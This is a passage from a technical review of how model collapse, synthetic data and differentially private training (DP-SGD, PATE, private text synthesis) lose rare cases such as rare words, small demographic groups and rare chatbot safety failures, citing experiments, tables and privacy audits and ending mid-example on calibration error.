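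The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under another. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the rise had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues find similar shifts in definition within the work of Shumailov and colleagues. In the bell-curve proof, the expected distance from the original data grows without limit because the average drifts, not because the tails disappear. In the OPT-125m experiment, the error leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

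Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to rise catastrophically in large models trained on web text, because they argue that developers keep their old data, add new real and synthetic data to it, and get better at filtering. They also point out that total collapse is extremely slow when samples are large. In the frequency-copying model, the expected number of rounds before collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with all public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset.

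They are much less reassuring about rare cases: they expect some real tail data to be lost, and write that "how many and how quickly is unclear." They know of no work that connects the tail-based definitions to whether data are replaced or accumulated. The main evidence for accumulation therefore concerns average error, which could stay level while rare cases disappear.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* helps to fill this gap by measuring rare words directly. Like Shumailov and colleagues, it fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, in this case for ten rounds. Some series received fresh human text in every round. The table gives each series' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and the share of the original rare words it kept. Perplexity started at 47.

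| Fresh human text in each round | Perplexity on human text | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Real data helped a lot, but even when it made up half of every round, the models lost about one rare word in nine. A model that writes one character at a time did far worse, keeping 4 percent of its rare words after six rounds without fresh text and 41 percent with 30 percent fresh text. Much of the loss came in the first round, when it misspelled most rare words. OPT-125m probably kept more of its rare words because its training before the experiment included many of them. Rare words are only a rough stand-in for rare behaviors, because a rare behavior can consist entirely of common words.

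Privacy projects, unlike web training, replace real data on purpose. When a company releases a synthetic copy of its chat logs to keep the originals private, outside evaluators have no real data to add. That copy may be only one round of generation away from the originals, which makes slow collapse unlikely, but a case with one or two records can disappear in that round.

### Generated data in large-scale pretraining

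In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied one round of training on a much larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the training text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest was synthetic text that a 7-billion-parameter model produced by rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

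Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. Textbook chapters alone gave notably higher error. Mixing in web text helped, and models trained with one third textbooks overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens. A likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of synthetic text is that rephrasing keeps much of a real page's content, whereas the generator must supply everything in a chapter written from keywords.

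Kang and colleagues say their results contradict the prediction that any synthetic data must eventually hurt. When they extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, nearly every mixture with synthetic text did better than web text alone. However, the regression theory behind that prediction assumes that the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data. In their experiments, the web text was unfiltered and the test text came from other sources, so the synthetic text may have helped because it was cleaner.

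The study provides less evidence about rare cases. The synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web text. Models did poorly on words that were common in the test text but rare or absent in their training data, including some Danish and Turkish words, although no dataset covered everything. Kang and colleagues judged the models mainly by average prediction error and didn't assess safety in depth, so a data mixture that speeds up training could still weaken a refusal the model rarely uses.

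### Data written to order

When developers specify what synthetic data should contain, they can request rare cases directly instead of relying on them to survive in a sample. *SYNTH*, a dataset described in *It's All Training* (2026), is a large example, with almost 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. In the part that teaches facts, the developers made 20 percent of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply. They did this because the remaining questions all had confident answers, and training on those alone would have taught the models always to answer.

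The models did learn to decline some questions. When the researchers questioned their largest model on 600 subjects outside its training articles, it declined to answer for 67 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for subjects the articles covered. A model of similar active size trained on web text declined only 7 percent of the time. The web-trained model had probably read about many more of these subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requested refusals. When the web-trained model did answer, 81 percent of its checkable facts were right, compared with 62 percent for the *SYNTH* model. These refusals also concern missing knowledge or nonsensical questions, so they don't show how well a model would decline a dangerous request it could fulfill.

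When a model is asked for examples of a category, the results can still be too similar. The *SYNTH* developers found that prompting one large model with rotating instructions produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats. They instead fine-tuned a separate model to write the questions, and for each question they randomly and independently chose six features, including the language, the style and the type of user. As a result, unusual combinations turn up far more often than in real traffic. For instance, if a fifth of the questions are in languages other than English and a fifth call for a refusal or hedge, about 4 percent will meet both conditions.

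The developers still have to think of every feature. *It's All Training* acknowledges that fully synthetic training requires them to design many behaviors, including refusal, that a model might otherwise learn from ordinary text. Evaluators who request test cases face the same limit, since nobody would have asked for examples of calculator hacking before someone had noticed it.

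## Experiments on classifiers: how private training affects small groups

Theory predicts that DP-SGD will hurt small groups, but not by how much in practice. Most of the experimental evidence comes from classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers can train a classifier twice on the same data, once normally and once with DP-SGD, and compare how much accuracy each group loses.

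### The first broad demonstration

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, made this comparison on several tasks, mostly with ε below 10. One model learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 photos of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Another learned to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases, private training lowered accuracy more for the small group. The researchers had made the tweet task easy by giving about 90 percent of the tweets an emoji that hinted at the answer. Even so, the private models did much worse on the African-American English tweets, while learning the standard English ones almost perfectly.

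They also trained a model on 60,000 nature photos in eight classes, ranging from 1,119 photos of ray-finned fish to 20,574 of birds. At ε = 4.67, the private model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on the large classes but much less accurate on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognized them well despite having relatively few photos.

In one test, language models learned to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with ε above 10 for the private model. The private and ordinary models both reached about 18 percent accuracy, but the private model used a narrower range of words. This loss barely affected average accuracy because common words account for most correct predictions.

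### Clipping and noise do more damage together

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They kept 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without private training, the model recognized 97 percent of 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced this to 93 percent. Using both, at ε = 6.23, reduced it to 77 percent, while accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99 to 98 percent.

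Noise alone did little harm because the gradients for the 8s were long enough to stand out from it. Clipping alone shortened the gradients, but they still pointed in a useful direction. With both, the signal from the two or three 8s in each batch of 256 was only about as large as the noise, as in the earlier toy example. When the researchers cut the class to 50 images, the model couldn't learn it at all with ε below 10.

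Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment with the same clipping limit and noise multiplier and got a much worse result. Private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on the digit 2 and by 68 points on the digit 8, from 93 to 25 percent. With a full set of 8s, accuracy on that digit fell by only 7 points, so the larger drop came from the scarcity of 8s rather than their shape.

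Much of the 68-point loss probably came from a poor training setting. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 0.05. When Xu and colleagues raised the clipping limit from 1 to 5, the loss on the 8s shrank to 11 points. The noise grows with the limit, so ε stayed the same. If most gradients exceed the limit, raising it fivefold has much the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold. With the higher limit, accuracy on the 8s was 82 percent, close to the 77 percent in the original experiment.

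### Why the larger group sometimes loses more

Xu and colleagues also trained simple models on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, to predict income. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost under ordinary DP-SGD and under their modified version, which clips each group differently.

| Data | Group | Records | Loss with DP-SGD | Loss with group-specific clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
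| MNIST, few 8s | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| | Digit 8 | 500 | 68.1 | 4.3 |
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch | Men | 30,273 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Men | 30,000 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| | Women | 10,000 | 24.0 | 4.4 |

In the Adult dataset, men outnumber women two to one, but they lost more accuracy. In the original Dutch data, the groups are almost equal in size, and men lost three times as much accuracy as women. Women lost more than men only when the researchers removed two thirds of the women from the Dutch data.

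The explanation lies in the length of each group's gradients. For one training step, Xu and colleagues show that the expected error in group k's average gradient is at most

(1/b_k) · [ C/ε + Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C) ]

where b_k is the number of the group's records in the batch, C is the clipping limit and the sum runs over those records. The first part comes from the noise (Laplace noise here, to simplify the analysis), and it shrinks as the group grows. The second is the average length that clipping removes, which more records don't reduce if their gradients stay long. By the end of private training on Adult, the men's gradients were on average more than three times as long as the women's.

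A group can have large gradients because it has few examples, or because its examples are varied or hard to classify. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) similarly traces unequal losses in small neural networks to the strength of each group's features, clipping and group size. Counting the examples of a rare refusal therefore isn't enough to predict whether private training will preserve it.

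### Clipping each group differently

The modified method, DPSGD-F, gives groups with long gradients a higher clipping limit. In each batch, the program counts how many of a group's gradients exceed a base limit and adds noise to the counts to protect privacy. It then sets the group's limit to

C_k = C₀ · (1 + share of group k above C₀ / share of the whole batch above C₀)

On the digits, this cut the loss on the 8s from 68 points to 4 and the overall loss from 11 points to 3. Part of the gain didn't require group information. A uniform limit of 5 gave a slightly smaller overall loss, 2.4 points, but the 8s still lost 11 points and the 2s only 1.5. Weighting groups by size worked badly. The 8s and 2s each lost 15 points, and the weighting made no difference on Adult, where size wasn't the cause.

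DPSGD-F needs a group label for every training record. It also protects groups unequally, because it sets the noise to cover the highest clipping limit. The group with that limit gets the stated ε, while groups with lower limits get stronger privacy.

### The same groups also get weaker privacy

Ordinary DP-SGD protects records unequally too. The stated ε assumes every gradient reaches the clipping limit, but the same noise hides shorter gradients better. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculated a separate ε for each training record from the gradients it produced during a particular run. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, these values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8.

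Records that the model fit poorly had higher values of ε, meaning weaker privacy protection. The average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44 percent higher than for cars, the class with the highest accuracy. When a model classified faces by gender, the average ε was 35 percent higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest accuracy. All these records remain within the stated privacy guarantee, but someone with an unusual record may get less protection than most people, while the model also learns less from that record.

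Narrowing the accuracy gap between groups can widen the privacy gap. Yu and colleagues warn that giving more weight to examples the model handles poorly would worsen the privacy disparity, and raising clipping limits for those groups would presumably do the same. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) presents a version of DP-SGD that evens out privacy risk between groups. At ε = 1, it lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on two image datasets and hardly at all on two tabular ones.

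### Noisy votes instead of noisy gradients

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) is an alternative to DP-SGD that does not modify the gradients. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabeled examples, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts. The developer then trains a "student" model on the winning labels and releases only the student. Since each private record is used to train only one teacher, it can change only one vote per example.

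*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on MNIST with 500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. At the same ε, PATE was roughly twice as accurate on the 8s. On a harder dataset of photographed house numbers, both methods recognized fewer than 5 percent of the 8s, even though the training set contained 2,500 of them.

PATE can also lose small groups because it splits the training data among many teachers. Accuracy on the 8s was best with about 10 teachers and close to zero with 250, when each teacher had only about two 8s. A pattern that appears in three records can reach at most three teachers, so the rest would usually outvote them. PATE also requires public examples for the teachers to label. If the private data were conversations, the public examples would have to include the rare requests, or the student would get no labels for them.

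### Pretraining can remove most of the gap

The strongest counter-evidence comes from larger models pretrained on public data. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, pretrained a model on 14 million public images, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on chest X-rays. They used very large batches, tuned the noise multiplier carefully and averaged the model's weights over many steps. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with a condition higher than a random one without it. On one dataset of 224,000 X-rays, AUC was 89.2 percent at ε = 8 and 90.0 percent without privacy.

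On a second X-ray dataset, they compared patients by age, sex, race and insurance, and by combinations such as race and sex. Over 20 training runs, the gap between each group's AUC and the overall AUC was about the same with and without private training. Results varied more for small groups but did not systematically disfavor them. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) similarly reports that, on a hospital's own X-rays, private training lowered accuracy but largely did not increase discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses.

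Berrada and colleagues argue that earlier studies had mostly measured the effect of lower accuracy, not of privacy itself. They tested this on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, where the private model reached 81 percent accuracy and the ordinary one 93 percent. To separate the two effects, they stopped the ordinary model's training early, at about 80 percent accuracy, and its weakest class did about as badly as the private model's. A developer who switches to private training may still have to accept a less accurate model and its larger gaps between classes.

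In the same paper, when the researchers kept only about 500 cat photos in the training data, a tenth of the usual number, the private model never predicted "cat" for any image. Its overall accuracy was still about 75 percent. Cats made up a tenth of the test images but only about 1 percent of the training images. If the test set had matched the training proportions, failing on every cat would have lowered average accuracy by only about one point. When the researchers kept a quarter or half of the cat photos, the private model did about as well on cats as an ordinary model of similar overall accuracy. Berrada and colleagues say nobody knows how small a group can get in real datasets before the model stops recognizing it.

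The subject of the pretraining data also matters. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) used 591,884 X-rays from five datasets. Private training at ε ≤ 1 lowered AUC by 17.8 points for a model pretrained on everyday photos but by only 5.1 points for one pretrained on chest X-rays. The model pretrained on X-rays also did best on the worst-performing demographic group. However, its pretraining used patient data without DP. Making that stage private too lowered its average AUC at ε ≤ 1 from 82 to 77 percent, still above the 67 percent for the model pretrained on photos.

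Among models pretrained on photos, the loss from private training can vary widely at the same ε. On one X-ray dataset at ε = 1, Berrada and colleagues reported a loss of 3.6 points, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported 14.6. The teams used different models, pretraining sets, training settings and test images, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference. It does show that ε alone is a poor guide to how much performance a private model has lost.

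### Recent replications disagree by dataset and metric

Better tuning doesn't reliably close the accuracy gap between groups in smaller models. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues trained small networks on six datasets at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. They were testing a 2023 claim by de Oliveira and colleagues that unequal losses mostly come from reusing settings chosen for non-private training. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the gap on four of the six datasets. Tuning the private model directly narrowed it on two of those four and eliminated it on one. The gap remained for the rare digit and for photos of people wearing glasses.

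The results also depended on the metric. On Adult, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, while on a dataset about employment it widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. This makes the X-ray studies less reassuring, because they rely mainly on AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks cases. Refusing a request is a yes-or-no decision that depends on a cutoff. If private training pushed the scores of all dangerous requests below that cutoff, a classifier could flag none of them and still have a high AUC, because it ranked them above harmless ones.

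Other recent work still finds large losses. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports cases in which private training preserved accuracy for majority groups but reduced it to nearly zero for underrepresented ones. A review of medical applications, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), found that few studies had tested subgroups thoroughly. Those that did showed that DP can widen gaps between demographic groups unless developers take steps to prevent it.

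### Most rare behaviors have no group label

These experiments apply most directly to the classifiers that sort a chatbot's messages for safety, because those classifiers have fixed categories and their developers can label examples of each. The 863 conversations flagged for self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M are not many more than the 500 digits or 500 cats in the experiments. A small classifier trained on them from scratch with DP-SGD could plausibly miss most self-harm messages and still have high average accuracy. A pretrained model would probably do better, and a developer could measure the difference with a labeled test set.

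That test set has to contain enough examples from the rare group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their gender classifier on 5,000 faces in the same proportions as the training data, so only about 83 were darker-skinned. If a model classified 80 percent of those correctly, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Collecting 83 examples of self-harm failures would take more than two million replies at the rate Williams and colleagues found, 3.7 per 100,000.

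A chatbot's rare behaviors are harder to study this way, because those that nobody has noticed yet have no labels. Without labels, group-specific clipping can't protect them either. Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which doesn't need group labels. It shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the long ones, so rare examples keep more of their relative influence. After tuning, it narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets compared with standard DP-SGD, but the researchers needed group labels to measure that gap.

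## Experiments on private synthetic text and tables

Private synthetic text doesn't need labels, so evaluators could read it to look for failures nobody has noticed yet. This helps only if the text still contains the rare cases.

### Why earlier tests looked reassuring

Researchers have often judged private synthetic text by training a model on it to do a simple task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Liu and colleagues, who built ContinuousBench, show that such tests reveal little. A four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 correctly classifies 94.2 percent of IMDB film reviews without training on them. Training on private synthetic reviews at ε = 10 raises this to 95.9 percent, and training on real reviews to 97.0 percent. For Yelp reviews, the whole range is 95.5 to 98.5 percent. A model could therefore score well even if its synthetic training data had lost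 almost everything specific to the original reviews.

Many earlier studies also used a large model to write the synthetic text and then trained a much smaller model on it. The small model may improve because it learns the large model's general abilities, rather than because the text preserves information from the private data.

ContinuousBench avoids both problems. It tests facts that the model can't already know, and it uses the same base model as generator and learner.

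### Invented creatures and fresh news

The benchmark has two collections of text, and the main experiments used about 200,000 records from each. One describes 600 invented Pokémon-style creatures, including their names, sizes and battle statistics. A typical question is what type of creature Boreling is, and the answer is ice. The other contains news articles published after the model's training data ended. One question is who the referee was for a cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025, and at least 648 articles support the answer.

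Liu and colleagues controlled the support counts for the creatures, so that a fact appears in either about 200 records or just one. They had to estimate the counts for news, where they counted an article as support if a language model answered the question correctly with the article in its prompt. They checked only articles that a search returned, so the true counts may be higher.

They used DP-SGD to fine-tune a generator on each collection, then sampled synthetic text from the generator. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on that text and tested it on the questions. The table shows the results for the four-billion-parameter model on facts with about 200 supporting records in the creatures collection or at least 200 in the news collection. It also includes MAUVE, a score for how closely the synthetic text resembles the original.

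| Training text | Creatures: correct answers | Creatures: MAUVE | News: correct answers | News: MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | – | 14.1% | – |
| Real text | 96.4% | 0.87 | 70.4% | 0.87 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 92.5% | 0.83 | 65.5% | 0.74 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 3.8% | 0.74 | 25.9% | 0.45 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 2.9% | 0.73 | 19.6% | 0.43 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the private text. The table uses the paper's detailed results, which agree with a separate breakdown by support count. The paper's main text gives 13.7 percent at ε = 100 and 3.86 percent at ε = 10 for the creatures, and 20.55 and 5.79 percent for news. In both sets of figures, the private text lost nearly all the creature facts, even at ε = 100, while ordinary synthetic text kept most of them. At ε = 100, the formula lets one record multiply the probability of an outcome by about 10⁴³, which is almost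 no privacy guarantee.

### What MAUVE measures

MAUVE converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how the real and synthetic texts are spread across them. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the two sets are more alike. Two separate samples of the real text scored 0.87 against each other here, so that is the practical ceiling for synthetic text.

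For the creatures, the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers nearly disappeared. The private text had the right style and topics but the wrong facts. For news, the score fell much further, so anyone checking it would have had some warning.

MAUVE is even less suited to finding rare failures. Liu and colleagues calculated it from samples of 1,000 texts. At the self-harm failure rate that Williams and colleagues found, about 96 percent of such samples would contain no failures.

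Choosing the generator with the lower average prediction error can also yield fewer facts. At ε = 100, the four-billion-parameter generator predicted unseen creature text better than a one-billion-parameter generator did. But when the larger model was trained on each generator's output, it answered 9.0 percent of questions correctly with text from the small generator and only 3.8 percent with text from the large one.

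### How many records a fact needs

Results on the news questions change with the support count. Liu and colleagues report these results in overlapping groups, such as all questions with at least 200 supporting articles. Subtracting each group from the next larger one gives separate bands, shown here for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | Real text | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 100 | Synthetic, ε = 10 |
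|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 855 | 5% | 43% | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| 200–399 | 294 | 14% | 59% | 52% | 16% | 15% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 13% | 76% | 72% | 26% | 22% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16% | 92% | 85% | 37% | 20% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 17% | 89% | 94% | 63% | 41% |

For questions with fewer than 400 supporting articles, training on private synthetic text was hardly better than no training. Liu and colleagues report that a gain appears at around 600 articles. In these bands, it appears somewhat earlier at ε = 100, while at ε = 10 it is small and uneven until 800. The highest bands contain few questions, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Even with 800 or more articles, training on private synthetic text at ε = 10 gave only about a third of the improvement that real articles gave.

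The top row also shows a loss that DP did not cause. For facts with fewer than 200 supporting articles, ordinary synthetic text gave only about 60 percent of the improvement from real text, though it did about as well as real text for well-supported facts. Theory predicts this loss of rare cases after a single round of generation.

Facts that appear in only one record are hard to learn even from real data. After training on the real creature text, the model correctly answered only 5.0 percent of questions about such facts, compared with 2.1 percent after ordinary synthetic text and 0.8 percent after private synthetic text. DP therefore had little to remove. The model saw each record less than twice on average, and it might have memorized more with longer training.

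These thresholds are much higher than for a noisy count, which needs only about 14 people in a category at ε = 1. If a failure as rare as those self-harm replies needed 800 examples to appear in private synthetic text, a developer would have to train on more than 20 million replies. This estimate is rough at best, and more data would also allow larger batches, in which the same noise has less effect.

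### Where the facts disappear

A fact can be lost while the generator trains, or later, when it writes the synthetic text and another model learns from it. To find out which stage caused the loss, Liu and colleagues trained the model directly on the real records with DP-SGD. It correctly answered 4.3 percent of questions about the creatures at ε = 100 and 2.5 percent at ε = 10. For questions about news, the figures were 27.5 and 21.3 percent. These results are close to those for private synthetic text, so most of the loss happens during private training.

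Liu and colleagues hypothesize that clipping is responsible. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. This may be only part of the explanation, because clipping shrinks a record's whole gradient by a single factor and so can't by itself preserve the record's style while removing its facts.

Noise may explain that difference better. The generator learns the general style from every record in the collection, but it learns any one fact from only about 200. Liu and colleagues allowed batches of at most 512 records, and at that size such a fact appears in about every second batch. A good way to separate the effects of clipping and noise here would be to apply each alone, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did in their test on handwritten digits.

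Better training might recover some of the facts. The batches were far smaller than VaultGemma's 518,000 sequences. Liu and colleagues' best learning rate for the larger generator on the creatures was the highest of the three they tried, so an even higher one might have worked better. They did use 16 times the usual batch size and about five times the usual computing power, so a careless setup doesn't explain the poor results.

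Some facts about the creatures survived private training, mainly their classifications, which a model can often infer from other details. For example, Boreling is an ice creature, and its classification is "Frost Geminon". Exact statistics, which can't be inferred from the rest of the text, were mostly lost. This fits Feldman's theory, in which an example matters most when the rest of the data doesn't help predict its label.

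ContinuousBench doesn't measure refusals or any other safety behavior. Liu and colleagues tested facts that the base model couldn't know, whereas a base model may already refuse most weapons requests. Their results are therefore more relevant to a new kind of failure that appears only in a company's own logs. Calculator hacking was such a failure when it first appeared, but it was also a general habit, which a generator might learn more easily than hundreds of separate facts.

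### Private text without training

Private Evolution generates synthetic text without DP-SGD. A language model writes candidate texts from a general prompt, and each private record counts as one vote for the candidate most similar to it. The developer adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the most votes, has the model rephrase them and repeats the process.

Liu and colleagues ran ten rounds at ε = 10 with a one-billion-parameter model. The synthetic text looked somewhat like the originals, but the model had made up the creatures and their statistics. After training on this text, a model's accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.2 percent on the creature questions and from 9.6 to 9.2 percent on news.

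Voting can only select from texts that the generator has written. If the generator would never produce a particular chatbot failure, the method can't reproduce it, even if that failure is common in the private records.

### A method that avoids rare texts by design

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out rare texts on purpose. They argue that differential privacy alone doesn't prevent a synthetic text from resembling one person's unusual message by chance, and that someone who wrote something very personal might still be upset to see a close match published.

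They therefore add a second guarantee, semantic support protection. A text counts as infrequent if fewer than t texts in the dataset lie within a distance r of it in embedding space. They mostly use t = 100 and r = 0.5. For every infrequent text v, the method must satisfy

Pr[some synthetic text lies within distance r* of v] ≤ δ*

where r* is the size of the protected zone and δ* is a small failure probability. In tests at ε = 4, with r* equal to r, δ* was near 10⁻⁵.

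The method sorts embeddings into buckets of similar texts. Each user reports their bucket with a fixed probability, which is one half at ε = 8. In this case, the server drops every bucket with fewer than 50 reports, so a bucket needs about 100 texts to be kept. For each remaining bucket, the system averages the embeddings, adds noise and turns the result back into text. Two separate servers do the work, so neither sees a user's message.

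Bao and colleagues measured recall, the share of real texts with at least one synthetic text nearby. They reported it both for frequent texts alone and for all texts.

| Dataset | Infrequent texts | Frequent texts, ε = 8 | All texts, ε = 4 | All texts, ε = 8 | All texts, ε = 16 | All texts, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaylorAI (user queries) | 66% | 95% | 33% | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| Instructions-2M | 90% | 34% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
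| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70% | 83% | 22% | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| Yelp reviews | 20% | 100% | 77% | 83% | 85% | 86% |

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, recall was 83 percent for frequent messages but only 26 percent for all messages. Combining the two figures suggests that only about 2 percent of infrequent messages had a synthetic text nearby. Removing DP raised recall for all messages only to 28 percent because the method still dropped small buckets, so the frequency rule, rather than the noise, explains most of the loss.

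DP limits how low the cutoff t can go. Bao and colleagues found that t had to be at least about 100 with their sampling rates and a δ of one in a million. In one test at ε = 8, the method reduced the 1.5 million messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M to 424 buckets. On the two datasets where they checked, it identified large buckets with precision and recall above 90 percent at every ε they tried.

The 863 self-harm conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M may not pass, because each bucket needs about 100 similar messages and people describe distress in very different ways. A popular jailbreak prompt that users copy word for word would have a much better chance. Bao and colleagues also removed all non-English messages before applying any privacy protection, which would have excluded the roughly 13 self-harm conversations in German.

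Semantic support protection nearly guarantees that the synthetic data won't contain the unusual messages. That may be the right choice for the people who wrote them, but evaluators can't use such data to show that a rare failure is absent.

### Tables can lose small groups or invent them

In synthetic tables, privacy protection can make small groups look too common as well as too rare. A simple way to make a private synthetic table is to count the people with each combination of attributes, add noise to the counts and generate records to match. The effect on small groups depends on how the program handles the noisy counts.

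Suppose a table has 10,000 people and 1,000 possible combinations of values, of which 900 are empty. At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise added to each count has a scale of 10. The program changes negative counts to zero, which leaves an average of five people in each empty combination and adds about 4,500 people who don't exist. When the program scales the total back to 10,000, a real group of 1,000 shrinks to about 690. A real group of five ends up with 5.5 people on average, and an empty combination ends up with 3.4.

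Small groups are then more common overall, but the table gives little indication of which ones are real, so an evaluator would get false alarms. The developer could instead publish only counts above the privacy threshold, about 132 at this ε. That would remove most invented groups but also nearly every real group of fewer than 100 people, so the evaluator would miss real cases.

Other generators measure only a few smaller tables, such as language by age, instead of counting every combination, and fill in the rest with a statistical model. This reduces the noise but can erase unusual combinations. If a generator measured language and topic separately, it would produce about 13 German self-harm conversations per million whether German speakers never raised self-harm or raised it ten times as often as everyone else.

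### Losing information does not prove that people are protected

Privacy audits show that losing rare cases from synthetic data doesn't guarantee the privacy of the people behind them. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested whether an attacker who already has someone's record can tell from the synthetic text that the record was in the training data. The attacker looks for small traces, such as shared phrases or synthetic texts with similar embeddings.

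The audit covered four datasets, three kinds of generator and five values of ε. Some attackers saw only the synthetic text, while others also had similar real texts or could run the generator. The targets included random records and high-risk ones, such as unusual texts or texts with rare labels.

Without DP, the best attacks on high-risk records had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. They identified 34 to 61 percent of the records that were in the training data, while wrongly flagging fewer than 5 percent of those that weren't. DP reduced the share identified to at most about 18 percent and the AUC to between 0.55 and 0.65, which is still better than chance at every ε.

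These results are consistent with DP's guarantee. At ε = 2, for example, it allows an attacker with a 5 percent false-alarm rate to identify up to 37 percent of the training records. But DP protected high-risk records less than random ones, much as Yu and colleagues found when they calculated a separate ε for each training image.

About 40 percent of the remaining leakage came from a tenth of the records. Some of this concentration may be due to chance, since the most exposed records changed from one release to the next. No feature of a record predicted whether it would be exposed, so a developer can't prevent the leakage by removing the strangest records. Sun and colleagues conclude that each release needs its own audit.

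Stadler and colleagues, whose earlier work Sun and colleagues cite, found that synthetic tables can also remain open to such attacks. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue in *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* that ordinary synthetic data shifts privacy risk onto unusual people, whose records can leave a distinctive trace because they don't blend in with many others. They warn that checking for copied records misses this risk.

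A dataset can be useless for learning a fact and still reveal who contributed to it, because learning the fact takes more information than identifying a contributor. A model needs a strong, specific signal to learn Boreling's exact statistics. An attacker who already has the record to compare needs only a slight statistical difference. Evaluators can't use that difference to find unknown failures, because they would first need a copy of the conversation they are looking for.

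## Experiments on confidence and abstention for unusual inputs

A classifier that has learned little about a rare kind of message can still be useful if its confidence on those messages is low, because a person can then check them. It is more dangerous when it is confidently wrong. Which of these happens depends on how well calibrated the classifier is.

### How a low average error can hide a large one

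Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

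Suppose a moderation classifier labels 1,000 messages. It is 95 percent confident about 800 of them and gets 760 right, or 95 percent. It is 70 percent confident about the other 200 and gets 130 right, or 65 percent. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is very low.

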